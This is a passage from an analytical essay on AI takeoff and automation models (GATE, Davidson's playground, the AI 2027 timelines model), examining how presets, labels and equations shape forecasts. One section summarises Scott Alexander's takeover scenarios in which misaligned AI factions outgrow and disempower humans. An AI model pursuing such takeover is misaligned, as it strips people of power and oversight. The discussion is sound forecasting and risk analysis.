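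The uncertainty add-on makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, but it doesn't change what AI can eventually do. In one of Epoch AI's examples, investors give a 50% chance that at most half of all tasks are automatable, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and only a 20% chance that AI can do everything. They invest less at first and revise their beliefs as AI passes each supposed limit. Their doubts slow the run down, but AI still reaches 100% automation.

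Epoch AI's documentation offers a way to stop automation at 80%, by having investors assign all their probability to that limit. But the *GATE* paper requires users to include full automation among the possibilities and keeps it as the true outcome. The paper also gives no default for the maximum share, so there was no obvious number to include in a bundle of median or 95th percentile values.

If investors had the same beliefs in both runs, a run in which automation stops at 80% of tasks would look just like one that reaches 100% until the first run levels off. With GATE's default bottleneck, total labour input in the 80% run could rise to about 60 times its starting level before people's work on the remaining fifth of tasks limited it. Epoch AI reports that such runs generally behave much like the default until they level off. The two runs might therefore give the same predictions for the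 2030s, but in the 80% run people would still have work that only they can do.

### When speed changes the outcome

One objection to this test is that a change of speed can be a change in kind. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski. Progress can be gradual, in the sense that no step is large, and still be too fast for anyone to react.

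A one-year takeoff can begin and end between two national elections. During a ten-year takeoff, a legislature can pass a law, find that it doesn't work and replace it. Regulators can hire and train people, and courts can settle the first disputes. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Davidson's model as useful partly because it helps decision-makers think about how long they would have to respond.

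The *Takeoff speeds report* gives more specific reasons why takeoff speed matters. In a fast takeoff, there is less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and fewer people are paying attention. Researchers have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and Davidson expects safety work to be most useful in that period. AI progress also has less time to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to gain a decisive lead. A slow takeoff gives earlier AI time to change the world before later systems arrive, for example by shifting the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity.

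These arguments are convincing, and they are compatible with the test. Laws, elections and training programmes run on calendar time. If a model tracked them alongside automation, a faster run would have fewer of them at each level of AI capability, and stretching its timeline would no longer make it match a slower run. Two presets can therefore describe the same future at different speeds in GATE's variables but different futures for a government. However, a slower run only gives institutions more time to act, and neither model includes anything that determines whether they use it.

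The reason for a slow takeoff also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats pace partly as a choice about how to use compute. It measures capability on a scale from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The paper cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that moving from 0 to 1 takes 1.5 years at full speed. Compute that a company spends on safety research cannot be used to advance the frontier. Two runs could therefore have the same slow capability curve, one because the company devotes much of its compute to safety and the other because the technical problems are hard, but only the first would include the extra safety research. The conservative presets represent the second kind of slowness, since most of their values make AI harder to build or investment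 slower to grow.

In the toy case with feedback, a slower takeoff also means less total time before full automation. With a gap fraction of 0.8, takeoff lasts 4.3 years and full automation arrives 6.5 years from the start. With a fraction of 0.4, takeoff lasts 2.2 years and full automation arrives after 8.6 years. People who think governments can prepare for AI they haven't seen yet should prefer the second run, which leaves 6.5 years before the 20% line. Those who think governments only act once AI is visibly changing the economy should prefer the first for its longer takeoff, even though it ends two years sooner.

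## How much uncertainty lies in the model rather than in its settings?

Each preset selects one of the futures that a model's equations allow, so adding presets cannot reveal a future that the equations rule out. GATE rules out a future that some AI researchers take seriously, in which AI improves its own software by several orders of magnitude within a year while the rest of the economy grows at fairly ordinary rates. Potlogea and Ho explain that GATE can produce such a jump only if the whole economy grows absurdly fast, for example more than 1,000% a year. A user who tried every combination of values in Epoch AI's ranges would therefore never see this future, and would learn nothing about how likely it is.

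### Which way GATE's omissions push

The limitations section of *GATE* covers some simplifications that probably make its results too slow and others that make them too fast.

GATE probably underestimates growth because technology outside AI never improves in it. AI adds workers to the economy, but those workers never invent a better battery or a cheaper drug. The model omits such improvements partly for a mathematical reason. If AI sped up research of every kind, growth would often become hyperbolic, meaning output would reach infinity at a finite date, and GATE's planner can't easily compare plans when future consumption has no bound. The method of solving the model therefore excludes some of the fastest futures, whatever settings the user chooses.

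GATE has no separate input for data, and this omission has the opposite effect. Automation may arrive too early in the model if developers run out of public training text, or if some tasks can only be learned through physical experiments. Epoch AI's documentation counts better data as part of software efficiency, so a user could imitate a general data shortage by lowering the ceiling on software. But that would slow progress on every task, whereas a real shortage would probably hold back nursing much more than translation.

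Measuring all algorithmic progress on one scale could make the dates too early or too late. For example, the scale treats a bigger training run as equivalent to better algorithms, however big the run gets. *GATE* cites Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph's finding that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. With GATE's default requirement of 10^36.5 effective FLOP and its default software ceiling of 10^4, physical training compute must reach about 10^32.5 FLOP, or 10^30 with the maximum help from extra runtime. The default run may therefore depend on training at an impractical scale. The limit would be looser if training went on for years, as it does in GATE, which treats all training as one continuous run.

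GATE's list of tasks is fixed, and the tasks differ only in how hard they are to automate. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, as some economists expect, full automation could come much later or never. Physical work could also delay it, since AI would probably need robots and other equipment to replace people in every job, as the launch post for *GATE* acknowledges. But GATE could also predict automation too late, because firms might concentrate on automating whichever tasks hold them back most, and GATE's planner can change the timing of automation but not the order.

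GATE probably overestimates AI investment, because its planner counts benefits of research that a private firm would lose to its competitors. The effect of competition itself is harder to predict, because a dominant firm might hold back a new system, while close rivals might rush theirs out. GATE also has no markets, and so no interest rates. Interest rates depend on what investors expect, so comparing actual rates with a model's predictions could expose errors years before the predicted growth was due.

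GATE's state variables are labour, capital, chips, hardware and software efficiency, total effective compute and the largest training run. None of them represents misaligned AI systems or political reactions to AI, although users can manually add caps on training runs or taxes on hardware.

Researchers are still finding factors that the models omit. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for "parallelization technology". Even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results. GATE and Davidson's model both include a penalty for parallel research, but it is a fixed number, so the organisation of research never gets better or worse during a run.

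### GATE's add-ons as structural tests

The direction of each bias isn't enough to work out the net effect, because the sizes of most biases are unknown. GATE's three optional add-ons help a little, since turning them on changes how the model works and shows how much the results move.

The first add-on makes investors unsure how much AI can automate. In Epoch AI's example, they assign chances of 50%, 30% and 20% to limits of 50%, 80% and 100% of tasks. Once AI automates more than half of tasks, investors can reject the first limit. The documentation splits its 50 percentage points evenly between the other two, which gives 55% for a limit of 80% and 45% for full automation. The formula in the *GATE* paper scales up the two remaining probabilities in proportion, as the rules of probability require, which gives 60% and 40%. Under either rule, investors become certain that AI can automate all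 tasks once it passes 80%.

The choice between the two rules makes little difference. The average limit that investors expect rises from 69% of tasks to 89% under the first rule and 88% under the second. A bigger weakness is that investors learn something only when one of the possible automation curves levels off, because the curves are identical until then. Real investors would presumably notice that progress was getting harder before it stopped.

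The second add-on, the R&D wedge, represents firms that invest too little in research because others share the benefits. It divides research spending by a number set by the user. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and found that AI investment in 2025 barely changed. This is probably partly because research spending has a weak effect in GATE, where dividing that spending by 10 lowers the rate of progress by only 28%. The formula that *GATE* prints for the effect of an extra dollar of research spending seems to lack a factor. Taken literally, it would make research look about seven times as rewarding with a wedge of 10, although the wedge is supposed to discourage research.

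Nearly all of the fall in first-year AI investment to about 15% of world output came from adding investor uncertainty to the wedge.

Potlogea and Ho don't report a separate effect for the third add-on, which stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. But when AI can do a share x of tasks, the add-on lowers the limit on total labour input by a factor of 1/(1−x). It halves the limit when AI can do 50% of tasks and cuts it tenfold at 90%. The restriction matters most just before full automation, then has no effect once AI can do every task.

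With all three add-ons switched on, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Even with the add-ons, growth passes 30% a year, Potlogea and Ho's threshold for "explosive growth", around full automation. The investors in this test thought AI was equally likely to automate all tasks or to stop at 30%, so they no longer doubt full automation once AI can do 40%. The slower growth at that point must come from the other two add-ons and from investment that the earlier doubts delayed.

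These results are some evidence that rapid growth in GATE doesn't depend on perfect foresight or on workers changing jobs instantly. But all three add-ons slow the economy down, so they only test whether GATE is too optimistic. None of them lets AI speed up research outside AI, for example. Potlogea and Ho also warn that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks to moderate the model's results will at some point be forcing it to give a particular answer.

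### The curve behind AI 2027

The form of an equation can decide which of its inputs matter. One example is the model that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with *AI 2027*, its month-by-month story about AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. The model estimates when that process might begin, with AI becoming a "superhuman coder" able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, examined the model's equations and code in June 2025.

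The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizons. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. Its two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, n doublings take

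4.5 months × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

However large n gets, the total stays below 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started.

The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach the forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, which were 1.5-month tasks for Jurkovic and ten-year tasks for Lifland. A month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000. The times exclude the model's adjustment for AI speeding up its own development.

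| Setting | Exponential, 1.5-month tasks | Exponential, ten-year tasks | Superexponential, 1.5-month tasks | Superexponential, ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 2.1 years | 3.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 7.5 years | 12.2 years | 4.9 years | 6.2 years |
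| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 17.2 years | 19.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |

The last row uses a deliberately absurd, weak starting point. This adds more than 13 years on the exponential curve but less than a year and a half on the superexponential curve, where the choice between the two thresholds no longer makes any difference. The initial doubling time matters a great deal on both curves. When a Reddit user made the same change to the starting point in the full simulation, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

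titotal fitted the superexponential curve and another fast-growing curve of his own to METR's eleven data points, using three parameters for each. Both fitted about equally well, so the fit didn't establish which was right. But for 2030, the first curve predicted an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

He also ran the model's equation for AI-assisted research backwards in time, an easy test that any modeller could use. It implied that AI progress in 2022 was only about 0.6 times as fast as in 2024. Yet Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. One fix would be to separate progress due to people from progress due to AI, and let only AI's part grow exponentially.

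Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He agreed to remove one argument for the superexponential curve and acknowledged that a graph the team had shared did not represent typical runs of the model. Shortly before the critique appeared, he had put online an updated model that treated the 10% reduction per doubling as uncertain. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

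Lifland kept the superexponential curve. He argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, and that a model restricted to what the data can confirm would leave out important influences. titotal answered that the curve takes AI from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, which is hardly enough time to build a new system. Lifland's argument makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't justify this particular curve. He estimated that someone who rejects the curve completely should consider a superhuman coder by 2027 much less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

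The model's code lets users choose between forms of growth curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, for example, sets the probability of superexponential growth to about zero. This option turns some structural uncertainty into an ordinary parameter, but only for curves that the modellers have programmed.

Newer measurements may not settle the question soon, because METR considers those above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, already has a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate.

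### How climate scientists divide up the uncertainty

Climate scientists have many models of the same system, so they can measure how much of the spread in their projections comes from the models themselves. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton set out a simple method in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009). They took 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future emissions, and divided the spread in temperature into three parts:

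1. Natural variability is how far each run's temperature fluctuates around a smooth curve fitted to it.
2. Model uncertainty is how far the models' smooth curves differ under the same emissions, averaged over the scenarios.
3. Scenario uncertainty is how far the average projection differs from one emissions scenario to another.

For global temperature, the largest source of uncertainty is natural variability in the first years, differences between models for the next few decades, and emissions by the end of the century. Flavio Lehner and colleagues (2020) checked the original method using seven models, each run many times from slightly different starting conditions, which let them measure natural variability directly. It worked well for the whole world but could be off by up to 50% for smaller regions, such as the British Isles.

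The same arithmetic works for the two AI 2027 curves, with the curves as two models and the three initial doubling times in the table as equally likely scenarios. The choice of curve then accounts for about 18% of the variance in the time to reach 1.5-month tasks and 35% for ten-year tasks. The doubling time accounts for the rest, so it is the larger source of uncertainty about both dates, though the choice of curve matters more for the longer tasks. These shares are based on only two curves, and adding a third could change them considerably.

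Properly separating model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty in AI models would require a different kind of preset. In climate research, an emissions scenario describes what people do, and each climate model then calculates how the climate responds. The AI presets set both how fast people increase spending and how well research responds to it. Modellers would have to agree on a few common paths for spending and policy, while keeping each model's own research returns and training requirement.

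The models would also need common outputs, starting with a shared definition of full automation. Measuring natural variability would require repeated runs with random elements, such as breakthroughs at random dates, because both models currently give the same result every time for the same settings. Even then, the spread between models could understate the uncertainty, because models that share sources, as these two do, can share mistakes.

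### Two models with similar inputs

The default values in GATE and the playground are close enough for a rough comparison. Their training requirements are half an OOM apart, and their research returns are nearly the same. Yet in Davidson's central run, AI can't do 20% of tasks until 2036 at the earliest. GATE projects 23% growth in world output in 2027, a rate that its default run reaches when AI can do roughly 30% of tasks. The two models therefore differ by about nine years on when AI will be able to do a substantial share of tasks.

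Some of that difference comes from the settings. GATE has a wider FLOP gap, so AI starts taking over new tasks with about 1.4 OOMs less compute than Davidson's 20% line requires. Compute in Davidson's model grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year before wake-up, so this accounts for three or four years of the difference. Most of the remaining five or six years probably come from the very large early investment by GATE's planner.

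In 2025, *GATE* called for a shared repository of such models and for exercises that compare their predictions and past performance. A useful first exercise would be to run GATE on the spending path from Davidson's central run. If AI then took until the mid-2030s to do 30% of tasks, the planner would account for most of the disagreement. If AI still reached 30% in the 2020s, the cause would have to lie elsewhere in the equations, such as GATE's option of replacing training compute with extra runtime.

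## What do writers and readers do with a named preset?

Most people who write about these models use the central preset and hardly mention the aggressive and conservative ones. Some report its output as a prediction, while others change a few values to match their own views. Open Philanthropy's reading guide for Davidson's report directs non-technical readers to a video, a blog post and then the playground. There they can load the "best guess" preset without having read his main arguments for its values.

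### Kokotajlo's recipe

When Davidson posted about his draft report in 2023, Kokotajlo replied with instructions for turning the central preset into a run of his own:

1. Load the "best guess" preset.
2. Lower the training requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.
3. Optionally, raise software research returns from 1.25 to 2.5, which Kokotajlo considers more consistent with the evidence.
4. Optionally, narrow the FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 2, because a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap.

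In the resulting run, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. The "singularity", when progress runs away, comes in mid-2028. Kokotajlo suggested using this run as a companion to a story about the next five years that he had written almost two years earlier. He was "tentatively making it canon" because the date was close to what he had expected when he wrote the story.

Skipping the fourth step can produce implausible results. If the gap stays at 4 OOMs, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 used. The model would then imply that AI could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work in 2023. With a gap of 2 OOMs, the requirement rises to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anyone who edits a single value in a preset can run into this problem, because the other values were chosen to go with the old one.

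The agreement between the run and the story is weak evidence for either, because they share their most important assumption, the training requirement Kokotajlo had in mind when he wrote the story. The run adds AI's help with research and figures for the years before 2028. Its 4% for 2024 is within the 1% to 10% that the 2025 update of Davidson's model later estimated for that year's best systems.

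Kokotajlo also recommended two exercises to anyone with ten minutes to spare. The first is to try to make the model reproduce the future you already expect and see how hard that is. The second is to go through the five to ten most important parameters and change only those you disagree with. The first exercise can show that an expectation needs strange assumptions. Davidson tried it in the playground and found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless the training requirement was at least 10^38 FLOP.

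The danger is that modellers can choose parameters to fit almost any expectation. Scott Alexander, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten, suspected that forecasters do this without noticing. He thought that when a model with many parameters gives an absurd answer, its author keeps revising the parameters until the answer matches what people around them already believe. Alexander pointed out that Davidson's 2043 forecast fitted the mood of the time very well, though he also thought the model might simply be good.

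The second exercise is safer for finding out where two people disagree. Kokotajlo had earlier done this with the spreadsheet behind Cotra's Bio Anchors report. He replaced her values with ones he found more plausible and looked for the changes that moved the dates most. The training requirement had the largest effect, so he wrote a post with five concrete examples of what developers could do with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, and asked people to argue about those. He treated the preset as a record of Cotra's opinion and used his edits to find which parts of it were worth debating.

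Another reader of Davidson's post worried that nobody at the funding organisations was having that debate. He guessed that most AI safety researchers would put the training requirement within two orders of magnitude of 10^31, which would leave Davidson's default in the tail of their estimates. He suspected that funders treated Cotra's weighting as a justified default, when it was an arbitrary choice that newer evidence should have changed. He admitted that his picture of funders was crude, and he had no survey of researchers to support his range. His worry is still reasonable, because people can accept a default without saying whether they agree with it.

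### Alexander's stories

In his review, Alexander edited the "conservative" preset but took the central case more or less as given. He called the central case the "mainline" scenario and described it in the future tense, with research speeding up enormously around 2040. Davidson reports percentiles of his simulations, and the Best Guess preset is a separate run, but Alexander wrote that Davidson gets the mainline scenario by averaging the simulations.

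Alexander then wrote *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, in which "CCF" stands for Davidson's compute-centric framework. He had talked to people involved with the report, Kokotajlo in particular. The post has three scenarios:

- AI systems mostly do what people want. Before they become too powerful to understand, people ask them for a way to keep the world safe, and it works.
- AI systems have somewhat different goals from ours, but there are many of them with many different values, and they find it useful to keep markets, laws and property. Humans end up poor and without much power, but the law still protects them. Kokotajlo gives something like this about a 5% chance.
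- AI systems outgrow people as European settlers outgrew Native Americans. People's safety then depends on whether some AI factions care about them, whether fighting them is still costly, and whether factions fear that they would be next.

Alexander then gives four shorter sketches. The first uses AutoGPT, a simple program that made GPT-4 prompt itself through a list of steps, to show that agents with goals need no great breakthrough. In another, a company or government offers misaligned AI systems a reward, such as their own data centre, for turning themselves in. In the third, all copies of one company's model share the same values, so the factions are the models of three to ten companies. The last is about why people wouldn't just stop building AI. Alexander answers that rival countries would each want the advantage, much as local rulers invited European armies into their civil wars.

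These stories differ in what AI systems want, how varied their values are, whether people keep their promises to them, and whether governments can coordinate. Davidson's model has no variables for any of this, so none of the stories comes from a change of settings. A user could represent a treaty that slowed AI down by entering slower growth in spending, but the model couldn't show whether rivals would respect the treaty.

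The stories share the model's assumption that progress is continuous and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Alexander expects any conflict between factions to happen within the three or four years of Davidson's takeoff curve, so one run of the model is compatible with both the happiest story and the worst one. The presets change the curve instead, and leave out what AI systems and governments do while it rises.

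### Defaults that became predictions

GATE's default run has circulated more widely than any of its bundles. Empiricrafting advertised its episode on GATE by saying that the "default scenario projects a whopping 23% global GDP growth in 2027", which it counted among the model's bold claims. The hosts took the preset as given and reacted to it as a prediction, despite Epoch AI's disclaimer.

*On Not Feeling the AGI*, a commentary on AI news, also takes the default as given and reports it as roughly 30% of additional growth a year. It lists some of GATE's omissions, but its main complaint is that legal and social obstacles matter most in the futures where AI doesn't take off, so GATE is least informative about the case people most need to understand. One reader had the opposite complaint, that Epoch AI's model understated the effects of AI over the next decade or two. This reader and the economists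 on the podcast were looking at the same model, and they could not tell from the label "default" whether its results were high, low or about right.

Potlogea and Ho renamed the default "GATE A" on their chart. "GATE B" is an edited version with the three optional add-ons switched on. GATE B's 12% growth at 40% automation is comparable to the fastest growth that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. One advantage of the new names is that "A" doesn't sound more probable than "B", but readers can't tell from the names what changed, so the chart needs a caption.

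Other readers use the playground to draw general rules. One participant in an online discussion inferred from it that takeoff could be fast or slow if full automation comes in the 2030s or later, but would almost have to be fast if it comes in the 2020s. This inference relies on many runs rather than a single preset, and it doesn't require believing the central dates, but it depends on Davidson's link between an easy final goal and a narrow gap.

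*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises another growth model with three named runs: "business-as-usual" (an unbounded range of tasks), "baseline AGI" (full automation in 20 years) and "aggressive AGI" (full automation in five). It also keeps the modellers' labels and calls the runs scenarios. According to the passages it quotes, growth reaches about 18% a year in the 20-year case, and output doubles every four years in the five-year case. These are nearly the same rate, since 18% growth doubles output in a little over four years. Wages also collapse in both AGI runs for the same reason, so "aggressive" here mostly means that the same outcomes arrive sooner.

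*Conference Report Threshold 2030* describes a different approach, in which participants worked from scenarios defined by what AI can do. In the second scenario, for example, AI beats people on 95% of well-scoped tasks but still can't combine tasks, handle varied responsibilities or communicate well with people. In the third, it can replace people in nearly all jobs. Participants then built worlds, drew causal diagrams of the economy and made forecasts. The scenario numbers don't indicate likelihood, and someone who disagrees about dates can still use the descriptions.

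### What "conservative" means

In the playground, "conservative" means slow. The conservative value for the delay between designing a chip and selling it is 2.5 years, about the time needed to build a new factory, while the aggressive value is zero. In ordinary speech, a conservative estimate is unlikely to turn out too high and a conservative plan avoids risk, but a slow run may not be conservative in either sense. For a government deciding when to have safety rules ready, the cautious assumption is an early date, so planning around the Conservative preset would be risky.

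Scientists and economists also call an assumption conservative when it works against their own conclusion. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* uses the word this way in its claim about automating most tasks within two decades. Assuming modest research returns strengthens that claim, but the post doesn't present such returns as likely.

The same number can be conservative in one sense and aggressive in the other. Davidson estimated how quickly AI could double the efficiency of software after the first human-level system. He assumed that training this system took 10^32 FLOP over four months and that developers then used a tenth of that computing power to run copies of it. That would be enough to run 100 million AI researchers, who would achieve the first doubling in about a month. Davidson calls these assumptions conservative because a smaller training run leaves less computing power for copies. In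 the playground, a training requirement of 10^32 FLOP is on the aggressive side, four orders of magnitude below his central value.

"Aggressive" has a similar problem, since the same value can both shorten takeoff and delay it. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggested that Davidson describe his conclusions as those of the model under certain parameter estimates, rather than those of an "analysis". This would help with all the labels. "Best guess" fits this advice fairly well because it implies that someone made the estimate. "Default" and "median" don't, and "median" may lead readers to think that half of all outcomes lie on each side of it.

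### How people weigh a list of possibilities

Psychologists have studied how people judge lists of possible outcomes, although none of the experiments described here used presets from an AI model. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide the reasons a car fails to start among several listed causes and "all other problems". People who saw the full list put 7.8% of failures under "other". A second group saw the list with three main causes removed, so to be consistent with the first group they should have put 46.8% under "other", but they put only 14% there. A preset menu has no "other", so someone comparing three presets is worse off than this second group.

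The number of options also affects how likely people think each one is. In a 2003 study, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. One wording made them compare Sunday with the rest of the week, and their answers leaned towards one half. Another made them think of seven separate days, and their answers leaned towards one seventh. If readers treat presets the same way, they start by giving each of three presets a probability of about a third, which is far too high for a run in which every parameter is extreme.

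Experts on emissions don't seem to consider every range of outcomes equally likely. In 2019, Emily Ho, David Budescu and colleagues asked them to compare the chances of different ranges of carbon dioxide emissions in 2100. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly gave some ranges more probability than others. Most users of a takeoff model, however, lack the years of knowledge these experts had.

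An option can attract people just by being in the middle. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice of cameras. When there were two, at about $170 and $240, half the people chose each. When they added a third at about $470, 57% chose the $240 one. People may judge probabilities differently from how they shop, but the result suggests that adding an Aggressive and a Conservative preset could make "best guess" more attractive without any new evidence for it.

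Stories also distort judgments of probability. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, yet the average estimates were 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break. Kokotajlo's readers saw a dated model run alongside a detailed story, and the detail may have made the run seem more likely than it would have alone.

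Some of these effects oppose each other, since giving each preset an equal share would favor the outer presets, while a tendency to prefer the middle would favor the central one. Showing people identical runs under the playground's labels and under the letters A, B and C would be an easy way to find out which effect is stronger.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-documented case of a label's meaning changing comes from climate research. Around 2010, researchers prepared four pathways of greenhouse gas concentrations so that all climate models could start from the same inputs. Each is named after the extra heating it causes in 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre for RCP8.5, the highest. Its authors placed it near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, and the pathways had no assigned probabilities.

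RCP8.5 described a world without climate policy, while modellers had built the other three pathways around limiting or stabilising warming. That made RCP8.5 a natural baseline for studies of what policy could achieve. Writers came to call this baseline "business as usual", which most readers take to mean what will happen if nothing changes. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still described futures without additional efforts as a range from RCP6.0 to RCP8.5, but many papers and news reports used only RCP8.5.

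Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in January 2020 to researchers presenting the climate scenario RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. They argued that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Policies at the time pointed to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to keep using it to study extreme risks, and they asked scenario developers to publish probabilities for their scenarios.

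Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year. They found that, of the pathways, RCP8.5 was the closest to total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020, within 1%. They also considered it the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that RCP8.5 was a poor guide to emissions from fossil fuels.

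The fit to past emissions is a weak argument for RCP8.5. The second-closest pathway was RCP2.6, which assumes very strong climate policy and was only 7.4% too low. If the highest and lowest pathways both come that close, fifteen years of total emissions can't show which one the world is on. The argument about mid-century is stronger, because someone studying floods in 2040 needs a pathway that is about right until then, whatever happens to coal by 2100. But that would only justify using RCP8.5 for a few decades, not calling its later decades "business as usual".

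The IPCC has since sided mostly with the critics. Its 2021 report on climate science called the likelihood of such high emissions low, and its 2022 report on mitigation stated that these scenarios are not typical "business-as-usual" projections and are useful only as high-end, high-risk cases. Both reports allowed that warming could be higher than expected for other reasons, such as a stronger climate response. The researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models have chosen a lower high-end case.

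AI presets share the conditions that let this happen. The aggressive and conservative presets have no probabilities attached, the names are easy to repeat without the parameter list, and a headline writer can easily present a "default" setting as a forecast. So far, though, writers have turned central runs into predictions, and there is no sign that the Aggressive preset has become anyone's standard case. Far fewer studies depend on these presets, so a misreading does less damage, but it is also harder to correct because no equivalent of the IPCC exists to issue guidance on them.

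Coal use has grown much less than RCP8.5 requires, so critics of RCP8.5 could argue that the high-end case was becoming less likely, whereas effective compute for AI has grown much faster than Davidson's central preset assumes. A reader who learned from RCP8.5 to distrust the most dramatic scenario would therefore be wrong to apply that lesson to AI.

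## How can a set of presets be built to differ in more than speed?

The easiest way to get a more varied set is to choose a low and a high value for each of two parameters and run all four combinations, keeping every other parameter at its central value. The next table shows this for the training requirement and the FLOP gap fraction in the toy version of GATE, where effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from 10^25.7 FLOP.

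| Training requirement | Gap fraction | Years to 20% | Takeoff in years | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 0.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 0.4 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| 10^36.5 FLOP | 0.8 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 10.8 |

Both runs with the lower requirement reach full automation after 7.3 years. But people live with useful, incomplete AI for less than three of those years if the gap fraction is 0.4, and for nearly six if it is 0.8.

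The table shows only two distinct futures, each at two speeds, because the training requirement affects only the pace in the toy case. Stretching the timeline of the 10^33 run with a gap fraction of 0.4 by about half reproduces the 10^36.5 run with the same fraction, and the two runs with a fraction of 0.8 match in the same way.

It would be better to vary the gap alongside a parameter that changes more than dates, such as ρ, which sets the strength of the bottleneck from tasks AI can't do. With the default requirement, AI can do half of all tasks after 5.4 years if the gap fraction is 0.8 and after 8.1 years if it is 0.4. By then, total labour input can have risen at most fourfold if ρ is −1, or 32-fold if ρ is −0.25. Combining these values would give four runs that vary both in when AI can do half of all tasks and in how rich the economy can be at that point.

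To find presets that differ in more than speed, a modeller can change one parameter at a time and check whether the times to 20% and full automation change by the same factor. If they don't, the parameter affects more than speed.

Crossing two values of each parameter doubles the number of runs with every parameter added. GATE's four most important parameters would take 16 presets, which is too many for a menu. Some combinations may also be impossible, such as a low training requirement with a wide gap in Davidson's model.

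### Choosing the outcomes first

Climate researchers also built their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) on two axes, but used outcomes instead of inputs. The axes are how hard it would be for a society to cut emissions and how hard it would be for it to adapt to a changed climate. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, defined the pathways as plausible trends in society and ecosystems over a century, without climate change or climate policy. Because the pathways leave out climate policy, other researchers can add a policy to each one and see what it achieves.

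O'Neill et al. (2015) placed five pathways on these axes. According to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *What are Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, both challenges are low in SSP1 ("Sustainability"), medium in SSP2 ("Middle of the Road") and high in SSP3 ("Regional Rivalry"). Those three alone would give an easy, a medium and a hard world, much like a conventional set of presets. In SSP4 and SSP5, only one challenge is high. Deep inequality in SSP4 leaves many people unable to adapt, although cutting emissions is fairly easy. In SSP5, growth based on fossil fuels makes emissions hard to cut but also makes people rich enough to adapt.

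The same approach works for takeoff. Suppose the two axes are the time until AI can do 20% of tasks (two or six years) and the length of takeoff (three or nine years). Solving the toy formula with GATE's default training requirement then gives the inputs that produce each of the four combinations.

| Preset | Years to 20% | Takeoff in years | Gap fraction needed | Growth needed, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
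| Early and short | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| Early and long | 2 | 9 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Late and short | 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
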